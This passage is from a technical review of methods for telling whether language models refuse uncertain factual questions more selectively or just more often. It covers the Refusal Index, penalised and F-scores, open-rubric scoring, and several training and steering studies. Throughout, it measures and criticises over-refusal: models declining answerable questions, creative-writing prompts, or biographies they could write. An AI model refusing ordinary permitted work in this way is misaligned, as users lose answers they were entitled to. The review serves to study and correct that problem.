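There is still a serious objection to using previously correct questions. They are probably the ones the model is most confident about, and a model that simply becomes more cautious will refuse uncertain questions first. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the standard theory, in which an observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold, and the threshold can move even if the observer gets no better at telling the cases apart. An intervention that only raised the confidence a model needs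 before it answers might make it refuse 28.6% of the questions it used to get right and 64% of those it used to get wrong. If the model is about as confident on unanswerable questions as on the ones it gets wrong, this extra caution could explain the entire fall.

A model's threshold for abstaining can shift with little change in its ability to tell when it should abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, the threshold moved clearly, but the score for telling the two kinds of task apart hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety refusals.

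Models also tend to refuse the answerable questions whose answers are less certain. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), models trained to weigh conflicting documents refused 89.8–100% of questions without enough evidence and 1.0–12.0% of answerable ones. They refused answerable questions more often when the documents gave less support for an answer. A test with only easy, well-supported questions would therefore make *g* too low and the residual too large.

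Previously wrong questions are still not a safe substitute, because a model may learn to refuse questions that lead to one kind of error but not another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on things the model associates with the subject from those that do not. When researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced the second kind of wrong answer, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of questions of the first kind. A question about an invented novel and one about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize may differ in a similar way, since the model has associations with Curie but not with the novel. The evaluator should therefore calculate the residual separately for invented subjects, false premises and missing information.

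Lucky guesses cause an error in the opposite direction. If the before model got some answers right by chance, the after model may be right to refuse those questions. Suppose 50 of the 700 were lucky guesses and the after model refused 64% of them, the same rate as for wrong answers. It would then have refused 168 of the other 650, which lowers *g* to 25.8% and raises the residual to 19.5 points.

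An evaluator can test how much the model's confidence matters by asking the before model each answerable question several times. In another invented example, the before model gets 500 of the 700 previously correct questions right on all eight tries, and the after model refuses 100 of them (20%). The before model gets the other 200 right on five to seven tries, and the after model refuses 100 of those (50%). Using the 20% rate leaves a residual of 23 points, and using the 50% rate leaves 5 points. The less reliable questions are probably more like unanswerable ones, but they also include more lucky guesses. The evaluator should report both residuals alongside the 17.9 points for all 700.

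## Do common scores tell better-aimed refusal from more refusal?

Many evaluations combine correct answers, wrong answers and refusals into a single score. Some of these scores go up when a model refuses more, even if it is no better at choosing what to refuse. Let *c*, *w* and *r* be the shares of answerable questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses. Three scores are common:

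accuracy on attempts = *c* / (1 − *r*)

F-score = 2*c* / (2 − *r*)

penalised score = *c* − *L* × *w*

The F-score is the harmonic mean of *c* and accuracy on attempts. In the penalised score, *L* is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. Pan and colleagues use *c* − *p*(1 − *r*), which ranks models in the same order as a penalised score with *L* = *p* / (1 − *p*). They set *p* to 0.2, so a wrong answer subtracts only a quarter of what a correct one adds.

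A separate hypothetical case shows how the scores respond to caution alone. A model faces 1,000 questions and would answer 400 with 90% accuracy, 300 with 70%, 200 with 40% and 100 with 10%. It can always tell these groups apart, and as it becomes more cautious, it refuses the hardest group first, then the next hardest.

| Refused | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempts | F-score | Penalised, *L* = 1 | Penalised, *L* = 3 |
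|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660 | 340 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 32% | −36% |
| 100 | 650 | 250 | 72.2% | 68.4% | 40% | −10% |
| 300 | 570 | 130 | 81.4% | 67.1% | 44% | 18% |
| 600 | 360 | 40 | 90.0% | 51.4% | 32% | 24% |

The model's judgement is the same in every row, but all the scores change. Accuracy on attempts rises at each step. The F-score peaks early because attempting a question raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is about a third here, so a model that maximised its F-score would attempt questions it would probably get wrong. The penalised score is highest when the model answers only if its chance of being right exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*), which is 50% for *L* = 1 and 75% for *L* = 3.

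In the main constructed example, the intervention raises accuracy on attempts from 73.7% to 83.3% and lowers the F-score from 71.8% to 62.5%. The penalised score falls from 45% to 40% with *L* = 1, but rises from −5% to 20% with *L* = 3. The after model has the higher penalised score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than one and a third times the credit for a correct one. A developer may need to know this before choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the after model is better at choosing which questions to refuse.

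### Tests and scorers that favour refusal

If every question in a test calls for abstention, a perfect score may not show that refusals are well aimed. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with no supplied context, and counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. A filter that blocks poorly supported answers scored 100% with GPT-3.5-turbo, as would a program that always printed "ABSTAIN". One of the filter's three signals is how much of the answer appears in the supplied context. Without context, that signal is zero for every question, which pushes the filter towards refusal each time. Hintsanen presents the result as a test of whether abstention can be enforced, not of factual accuracy, and it supports no stronger claim.

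A second test in the same paper has 50 questions, ten of them answerable. Refusing all 50 would score 80%, the same as the filter alone scored with GPT-4o-mini. With a prompt to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the model scored 98% and wrongly refused one of the ten answerable questions. But with only ten answerable questions, the true rate of false refusal could be from under 1% to about 45%.

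A scorer can also give credit for refusing answerable questions. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes this problem with LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations. Some of LoCoMo's questions are adversarial, and refusing them is correct, so the scorer could give credit for a refusal if the reference answer did not appear word for word in the text the model had retrieved. But that text might contain the answer in other words, and the model would then get credit for refusing a question it could have answered.

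If such a scorer counted half of all refusals in the constructed example as correct, the before model would appear to have 725 correct answers instead of 700, and the after model 700 instead of 500. The apparent drop in correct answers would be 25 instead of 200.

Joshi's correction, refusal-aware F1, gives zero to any refusal of an answerable question. Other responses get the usual F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and is different from the F-score above. Adversarial questions keep their own rule, since refusing them is right. The correction removes the undeserved credit, but it scores a refusal the same as a completely wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. Joshi uses it for diagnosis, not as a headline score, and recommends tracking refusal rates alongside accuracy.

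### Measuring selectivity

Selectivity is how much more often a model refuses questions it would get wrong than questions it would get right. In the constructed example, the after model refused selectively, declining 64% of the questions previously answered wrong and 28.6% of those previously answered correctly. Even so, its refusals replaced more correct answers (200) than wrong ones (160).

To tell whether the intervention improved selectivity, the evaluator has to measure it for both models, which forced answers make possible. Before the intervention, the model refused 1.4% of the questions it could answer (10 of 710) and 13.8% of those it couldn't (40 of 290). Afterward, the rates were 27.5% (190 of 690) and 67.7% (210 of 310). The ratio between the two rates fell from about 10 to 2.5, while the difference grew from 12 points to 40. Selectivity got worse if judged by the ratio and better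 if judged by the difference, because both depend on how much the model refuses overall.

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to avoid this dependence. If we knew each question's chance of being refused and its chance of being answered wrongly, we could rank the questions by each, and the index would be the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, as they would be for a model that refused at random. A model that tended to refuse questions it could answer correctly would score below 0.

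A single run shows whether the model refused but not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the index from a normal run and a forced run. The results form a two-by-two table, shown here for the after model in the constructed example.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first run | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Refused, then forced to answer | 190 | 210 | 400 |
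| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its tendency to get it wrong. The model refuses if the first score passes a threshold and is wrong if the second passes another. A Gaussian copula links the scores, which means that after each is rescaled to a normal distribution, the two are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*.

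1. Set the refusal threshold so that 40% of questions exceed it, which puts it 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. Set the error threshold so that 31% exceed it, at 0.50.
2. Find the value of *ρ* that best fits the table. If the scores were unrelated, 12.4% of questions (40% × 31%) would be both refused and wrong. The observed share is 21%, which requires *ρ* ≈ 0.58.
3. Convert *ρ* to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2), which gives 0.56.

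The same calculation gives 0.59 for the before model. The after model refuses far more often but, by this measure, is no better at choosing what to refuse. The before model's figure is based on only 50 refusals, so the small drop could easily be due to chance.

### How reliable is the Refusal Index?

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on five datasets, including SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions and answered 9% correctly, while GPT-4.1 refused 6% and answered 34% correctly. GPT-4.1 had the higher F-score (0.35 against 0.15), but Claude Sonnet 4 was better at separating what it knew from what it didn't, with a Refusal Index of 0.52 against 0.28.

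One experiment tested whether the Refusal Index stays the same when only caution changes, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The normalised difference for each score is the difference between the most-refusing and least-refusing runs, divided by the score's average. Across the five models reported, this difference averaged 0.07 for the Refusal Index, −0.54 for the F-score and 0.49 for accuracy on attempts.

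The average change of 0.07 understates how much the index moved, because positive and negative changes cancel out. Individual changes ranged from −0.19 to 0.42, and their average size was 0.18, which is still only a third of the F-score's. The largest change was for Gemma-3-12B. Its published index of 0.25 also lies outside its own 95% confidence interval, −0.07 to 0.19, so its results deserve little weight.

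The Refusal Index also correlates with a more direct measurement that takes far more computation. Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the share of responses that were not refusals as the model's confidence. They calculated AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right has higher confidence than one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with this measure, the highest of the scores they compared.

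The Refusal Index ranked models less consistently than the F-score across eight test settings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score. Much of the F-score's consistency arises because some models know more or refuse more than others. With the effects of correct-answer and refusal rates statistically removed, agreement was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for the F-score.

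The evidence for the Gaussian copula itself is weaker. It fitted better on average than three alternatives, but once the totals of a two-by-two table are fixed, only one cell is free to vary. A formula with one adjustable parameter can usually match that cell exactly, so a good fit is weak evidence for this particular formula. The stability across prompts is better evidence, because comparing prompts tests whether a value estimated at one refusal rate still holds at another.

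The index also depends on the model answering when it is forced to. Pan and colleagues mark any refusal in the second run as a wrong answer, so a model that keeps refusing would look more selective than it is. If the after model in the constructed example refused again on 50 of the 190 questions it could answer, its index would rise from 0.56 to 0.69. The evaluator should therefore report how many refusals remain in the second run before relying on the index.

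Pan and colleagues add that the index may not apply to safety refusals, and that it needs about 25% more questions to be as stable as the F-score or accuracy on attempts.

The index can't be calculated on unanswerable questions alone, because every forced answer would be wrong, leaving no differences in error to compare. Two of the five datasets had this problem, so Pan and colleagues mixed each with an equal number of answerable Wikipedia questions. For the five models shown, the index averaged 0.24 and 0.32 on these mixtures, compared with 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions alone. Results on answerable questions may therefore overstate how well a model handles unanswerable ones.

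### Moving along a curve or improving it

We can also plot the four rows of the first table as points on a curve, with the share of correct answers on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis. Becoming more cautious moves a model along its curve, so it gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Getting better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't raises the curve, so the model gives more correct answers at the same error rate.

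Moving along the curve can mean losing many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time when it answered everything. Its confidence scores were well calibrated, so answers given with 70% confidence, for example, were right about 70% of the time. But the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by refusing low-confidence questions, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in earlier studies of factual questions, it still had to discard about 28%.

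Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding what to refuse. Yona and colleagues argue that many claimed reductions in hallucination amount to moving along an existing curve, giving up correct answers to make fewer errors. They ask researchers to plot the whole curve and show that a new method keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

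In the constructed example, the intervention reduces wrong answers from 25% of questions to 10% and correct answers from 70% to 50%. These two points don't show whether the curve has changed, because we don't know how many questions the before model would answer correctly at an error rate of 10%. The copula fitted to its results predicts about 54%. On this estimate, the after model is slightly worse than the before model would be with a more cautious prompt. But if the before model's Refusal Index were 0.48 instead of 0.59, the prediction would drop to 49%, about the same as the after model's 50%.

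It is better to measure the curve than to predict it. The evaluator can run the before model with several increasingly cautious prompts, on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. The after model gave unsupported answers to 25% of the unanswerable questions. If a cautious prompt brings the before model to the same 25% and it still answers more than 50% of the answerable questions correctly, the prompt would have been the better intervention. If it answers far fewer correctly, the intervention being tested did more than raise the model's threshold for answering.

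### Telling the model how it will be scored

A model's position on its curve also depends on the scoring rule it assumes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, compared models to students who guess on hard exam questions instead of admitting uncertainty. Their later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), argues that evaluations encourage this guessing. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

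They propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, the prompt might state that a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining *t*. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. This is equivalent to a penalised score with *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*), so *t* = 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. The difference is that the prompt includes the scoring rule, so the model can adjust its caution to the penalty.

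In their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, when the prompt stated no scoring rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, both models answered nearly everything, and GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

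The change in instructions also works as a form of forced answering. GPT-5-mini attempted an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the extra attempts were therefore correct, compared with 43% of the attempts it made when it was free to decline. This means it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method generates two answers, prompts the model to judge whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the model's score without the method, then with it.

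| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy for every model but improves every score under a stated rule. The gains at *L* = 0 come from a different procedure. Wrong answers carry no penalty there, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. These gains therefore show only that a system given the rule can stop abstaining when abstaining doesn't improve the score, not that abstaining improves accuracy.

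At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by refusing everything. The models nearly always abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not enough, which shows that a model can respond to the stakes and still be overconfident.

Like any penalised score, a single open-rubric score mixes what a model knows with how well it chooses what to refuse. Testing at several penalties is more informative because each penalty gives another point on the model's curve. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

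Some developers have begun to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, which uses a "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This improves on accuracy, but a model could get a net score of 40% by answering 50% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly and refusing the rest, or by never refusing and answering 70% correctly and 30% wrongly. Readers need the separate shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to tell these models apart.

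## How much was refusal in published training and steering studies?

Few published studies track answers question by question, and fewer still make a model answer the questions it refused. But the published totals are often enough to tell whether an intervention made the model better at choosing which questions to refuse or only made it refuse more. Sometimes the totals also show that the model lost correct answers for a reason other than refusal.

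### Early refusal training and what came after

Early refusal training, such as R-Tuning, taught a model to say "I don't know" to the training questions it had answered wrongly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which such training lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The model had a net loss of more than a third of its correct answers on each dataset. These figures alone don't show how many of the lost answers became refusals.

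Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the training data. First, questions that look alike to the model can receive opposite labels. For example, if a model answers "Chicago" when asked where O'Hare airport is and where Rockford airport is, the method trains it to answer the first question and decline the second. Second, the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. In one trial run, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on multiple-choice questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model improved on 69% of the questions where it had given the correct option a probability below one half, although the method would still have labeled those questions for refusal.

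The paper's own method, CRaFT, drops the questions on which the model improves in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of and the wrong ones it was least certain of. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on TriviaQA questions and tested on new questions from TriviaQA and on Natural Questions (NQ). The refusal columns show what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

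| Share of questions (%) | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | NQ correct | NQ wrong | NQ refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 21.0 | 48.5 | 30.5 |
| Early refusal training | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for excessive refusal, but on TriviaQA it refused more often than the early method and gave fewer correct answers. They base the claim on a score of their own:

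score = *c* − *w* × (*c*₀ / *w*₀)

where *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and *c*₀ and *w*₀ the shares before. This is a penalised score in which a wrong answer costs as much as the before model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, about 2 here. A model that refused at random would score zero. CRaFT scored 21.5 on TriviaQA and the early method 18.8, so CRaFT struck a better balance at that penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, the early method would come out ahead.

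The difference is larger on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The early method lowered correct answers from 66.8% to 63.9% and wrong ones from 33.1% to 21.6%. CRaFT lowered correct answers to 53.3% and wrong ones to 9.6%. CRaFT scored higher, 34.0 against 20.4, but lost more than four times as many correct answers.

On Natural Questions, most of the fall in correct answers after both kinds of refusal training seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used unaltered answers from the same source and never taught the model to refuse, cut correct answers from 40.3% to 21.0%. Correct answers were only 2 to 4 points lower after refusal training than after ordinary fine-tuning, while wrong answers were more than 20 points lower. An evaluator who compared the refusing models only with the original would probably blame refusal for the whole fall in correct answers. The refusals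 would also look almost random, because the models refused more than half the questions but their accuracy on the rest stayed at about 40%, the same as before training.

This comparison uses totals, so each version may have lost different answers. Oddly, 30.5% of the responses from a model trained only to answer were neither right nor wrong, and some of them may have been malformed. Zhu and colleagues tested only questions that have answers, so their results don't cover false premises or invented entities. They also did not force answers to the refused questions.

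### A low error rate with many refusals

Some released models also combined low error rates with frequent refusal. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on HalluLens, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of wrong answers on the questions it attempted, 26.84%. But it refused 56.77% of all questions and answered only 31.62% correctly, far fewer than GPT-4o did.

Bang and colleagues call all these refusals false because the questions come from Wikipedia pages that the models have presumably seen in training. But a model may be unable to recall what it has seen, so 56.77% is an upper limit on the share of questions the model could have answered but refused.

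Comparing two models of equal size in the same test suggests how far below that limit the true figure might be. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct refused 52.03% of the questions and answered 30.08% correctly, while the later Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 20.01% and answered 39.84% correctly. The later model's attempt rate was 32 percentage points higher, and its share of correct answers was about 10 points higher. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, fewer than a third of the extra attempts succeeded, so the older model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But the two versions differ in training, so this is only a rough guide.

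The pattern across topics also suggests that the refusals were selective. The Llama models refused more often on obscure topics, and the 405B model's error rate changed little between obscure and popular topics. GPT-4o rarely refused and made more errors on the obscure ones. When Bang and colleagues asked for paragraph-length answers and left out the most obscure pages, the 405B model refused only 8.93% of the time. Since HalluLens compares finished models, it can't show which part of their training produced the refusals.

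### Training that kept correct answers

Software that runs a language model can save memory by discarding part of what the model has stored about a long text. If the discarded part held the answer to a question, the question becomes unanswerable. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) checked whether the short phrases needed for each answer had survived. They then trained a small set of parameters added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the model would answer if the phrases had survived and give a fixed refusal if they had not.

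On the 366 test questions whose evidence was no longer in the text, unsupported answers fell from 232 to 7. On the 97 whose evidence remained, correct answers rose from 47 to 54. Refusals of answerable questions also fell, from about 17 to 9 in the tests that kept 50% or 80% of the text, which supplied 91 of the 97 answerable questions. A general increase in refusal cannot explain these results, because the model refused more unanswerable questions but fewer answerable ones.

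The model might still have learned to refuse whenever much of the text was missing, since nearly all the heavily cut texts were unanswerable. A rule that refuses whenever less than 80% of the text remains, without reading it, would be right on 93% of the test, compared with 84% for the trained model. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari therefore removed the answer-bearing words from answerable texts and restored other words to keep the length the same. A version of the model trained on several compression methods refused 16.5% of the original texts and 56.7% of the altered ones, so it responds to missing evidence. But the model trained on a single method gave an unsupported answer in all four cases where 80% of the text remained without the necessary phrase, so it probably relies partly on how much text is left.

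The figures also depend on how the model received the shortened text. In these tests, the surviving words formed an ordinary prompt. When the model worked from a compressed memory, as it would in real use, the model before training got 4 of the 97 answerable questions right. A version trained for that setting got 24 right. With 80% of the text kept, the trained version answered 22 of 69 answerable questions correctly and 21 wrongly, and refused the other 26. Training helped a great deal in this setting, but the model had few correct answers to preserve.

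Some of the labels are also doubtful. GPT-5, acting as a judge, confirmed that the surviving text was sufficient for only 123 of 200 examples labelled answerable, so some refusals counted as mistakes may have been right. The trained refusal is always the same sentence, so the test cannot show whether the model can identify what information is missing.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) included a placebo control, which most training studies lack. The task was to decline to act on an analysis whose evidence did not support its causal claim, for example because it counted only survivors. Yin trained Qwen2.5-14B on examples of good judgement and then with rewards for it. A placebo model went through the same training with the claims and answers shuffled so that they no longer matched. Yin prompted each model to act on the analysis, without inviting it to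 look for flaws.

| Model | Correct refusals of flawed analyses (%) | Refusals of sound claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 8.9 |
| General reasoning model | 10 | 28.5 |
| Trained on matched examples | 100 | 1.1 |
| Placebo | 5 | 91.1 |

The trained model identified the specific flaw in each analysis, while the placebo refused most of the sound claims and rarely refused a flawed one correctly. Practice at refusing can't explain the trained model's success, because the placebo had the same practice. The automatic judge was also a weak scorer. It marked 56.2% of the placebo's responses to flawed analyses as correct, while raters who did not know which model had written them marked 5% as correct.

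Each model received only 40 flawed analyses, so even with a score of 100%, the true rate could be as low as about 91%. The raters were two AI sessions, and Yin did not record which models they used. The 1.1% comes from an automatic judge, and 276 of the 281 sound claims were of the same kind as the training examples. Although the trained model made better decisions, Yin found almost no sign that it checked any figures. The study did not test factual recall, so it does not show whether the model lost any knowledge in training.

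### More refusals with little better aim

Fine-tuning can also encourage guessing, because the answers a model learns to imitate may contain facts it doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of removing such facts from the training answers. The strictest, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims and asks the model five questions about each one before fine-tuning. If the model can't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrites the answer without it. If too little remains, a refusal replaces the answer.

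Becker and colleagues tested the resulting models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers. They report the precision and recall of the refusals, counting a refusal as right only on an unanswerable question. Recall Rewrite had the highest recall and the lowest precision on every set. Because the sets are balanced, the refusal rate on answerable questions follows from the two:

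false refusal rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table applies this to Qwen 3 4B after standard fine-tuning and after Recall Rewrite.

| Type of unanswerable question | Refused, unanswerable: standard → Recall Rewrite (%) | Refused, answerable: standard → Recall Rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 56.6 → 64.1 | 11.5 → 22.5 |
| Invented concept | 43.9 → 66.3 | 11.7 → 26.6 |
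| Real question with an invented noun | 50.7 → 79.1 | 24.2 → 47.3 |

On questions with false premises, Recall Rewrite increased refusals more for answerable questions (11 points) than for unanswerable ones (7.5 points). On the other two sets, the increase was 5 to 8 points larger for unanswerable questions. Much of the gain therefore looks like generic refusal. The F1 score doesn't show this, because it is higher with Recall Rewrite on all three sets, including the one where overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%.

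In another test, the models were asked to write short biographies of 500 people. After Recall Rewrite, the model declined to write 252 of them, compared with 4 after standard fine-tuning, and the number of claims backed by Wikipedia fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Yet FActScore, a common factuality measure that counts a refusal as fully supported, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Without refusals, the score rose from about 34 to 52, so refusals account for more than half of the apparent gain. Even the smaller rise may come partly from the model declining to write the hardest biographies.

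When Becker and colleagues compared the models person by person, they found that nearly all the biography refusals concerned people about whom the standard model had made false claims. Recall Rewrite also refused some tasks that require no facts. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Those refusals account for its entire loss on that test, since the two models scored almost the same on the remaining prompts. On grade-school mathematics, it refused nothing but scored 2.3 points lower than the standard model, which may be ordinary variation between training runs.

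Models trained on the same number of refusals can later refuse at very different rates. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of a model on 302 refusals and 1,777 answers each, varying only the share of claims in the answers that the model already knew before this training. The version trained on only known claims declined to write 214 biographies, while the version trained on only unknown claims declined 4. Answers full of unfamiliar facts apparently taught the model to keep guessing despite the refusals. Becker and colleagues did not force the models to answer, so their results can't show how many of the 214 biographies the first version could have written accurately.

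Prompts give similarly mixed results. In the TriviaQA test by Zhu and colleagues, instructing the untrained Llama 3 model to say "I don't know" when appropriate lowered its wrong answers by 12.4 points and its correct answers by 12.9. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari also tried a prompt telling the model to refuse if the evidence was insufficient. With 80% of the text kept, the prompted model refused 49% of the answerable questions, compared with 17% without the prompt and 3% after training.

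A prompt can even make a model worse at both answering answerable questions and rejecting contradictory ones. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) prompted the small model Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions correctly rejected fell from 0.300 to 0.050. Madiraju does not divide the lost answers into refusals and errors, so we can't tell how much of the first fall came from excessive caution. Since the model also rejected fewer contradictory questions, the extra labelling step may simply have made it less accurate overall. This was one prompt on one model, so it is not evidence against such prompts in general.

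In Madiraju's other experiments, the result also depended on the type of unanswerable question. When a question included an irrelevant invented detail, such as a person's birthplace, the same model said 85% of the time that the question could not be answered. When the invented detail was a price that could go into the calculation, the rate fell to 55%. A study that creates unanswerable questions only by deleting information would miss this weakness.

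### Steering towards "unknown"

Steering cannot erase facts, so an evaluator needs to find out which answers the added vector turns into refusals. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, counted these refusals separately for correct answers and two kinds of error. They gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, and collected one main answer and five sampled answers to each question from each model. They classed an error as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the main answer, and as confident if at least four did.

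Researchers found a direction for "unknown" by averaging a model's activations on questions where none of its six answers was correct, then subtracting the average for questions where at least one was. Adding this vector during generation made the model abstain more often.

| Rise in abstention (percentage points) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
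| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The last row is a control. Adding any large enough vector disturbs a model, and that alone may turn an answer that was only slightly more likely than abstaining into "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with a random direction, at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences as much as the original direction did. Subtracting the abstentions caused by the random direction, which estimate the effect of disturbance, leaves 37, 21 and 17 points on uncertain errors for the three models. The control is imperfect because two vectors that disturb unrelated sentences equally may not disturb the test questions equally.

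In the table, abstention rose much more on uncertain errors than on confident ones. A stronger push in a random direction, used as a control, produced the same pattern because uncertain answers are easier to change. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that the vector carries information about what the model doesn't know. Better evidence for the "unknown" direction is that it produced far more abstention than a random direction for the same disturbance.

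Percentages also don't show the sizes of the groups. In Gemma, steering turned roughly 60 uncertain errors and a dozen confident ones into abstentions, and lost 5 of 644 correct answers. The trade-off was less favourable in Llama, which abstained on about 90 more errors of the two kinds but also on between 30 and 60 questions it had answered correctly. That range is an estimate based on the three models' accuracy, which was between 11% and 21%.

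Sadeghi and Becker divide errors by confidence but keep all correct answers together, so their results don't show how confident the models were in the correct answers they lost. The results therefore don't rule out that steering affected uncertain correct answers as much as uncertain errors, in which case it only raised the confidence threshold for answering. The steering direction may also reflect abstention more than recognition, because the models declined between 57% and 78% of the questions before steering, and those refusals made up most of the "no correct answer" group used to calculate the direction.

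Steering only selected questions improved the trade-off between preventing errors and keeping correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker used a classifier that reads the model's activations before it answers, and added the vector only where the classifier predicted no correct answer. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering turned more uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models, by 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Because both methods lost the same number of correct answers, the improvement reflects choosing questions better rather than greater caution. However, every PopQA question has an answer, so the study did not measure the effect on questions with false premises or invented entities.

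Comparing a steered feature with a random direction can rule out disturbance alone as the cause of abstention, but it can't show that the model normally uses that feature to decide when to abstain. Che and Li tested whether Gemma 2 2B normally uses a feature that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had found to respond to unfamiliar entities. Adding that feature's direction, at about twice the size of the model's own activations, made the model abstain on nearly all questions about unknown entities.

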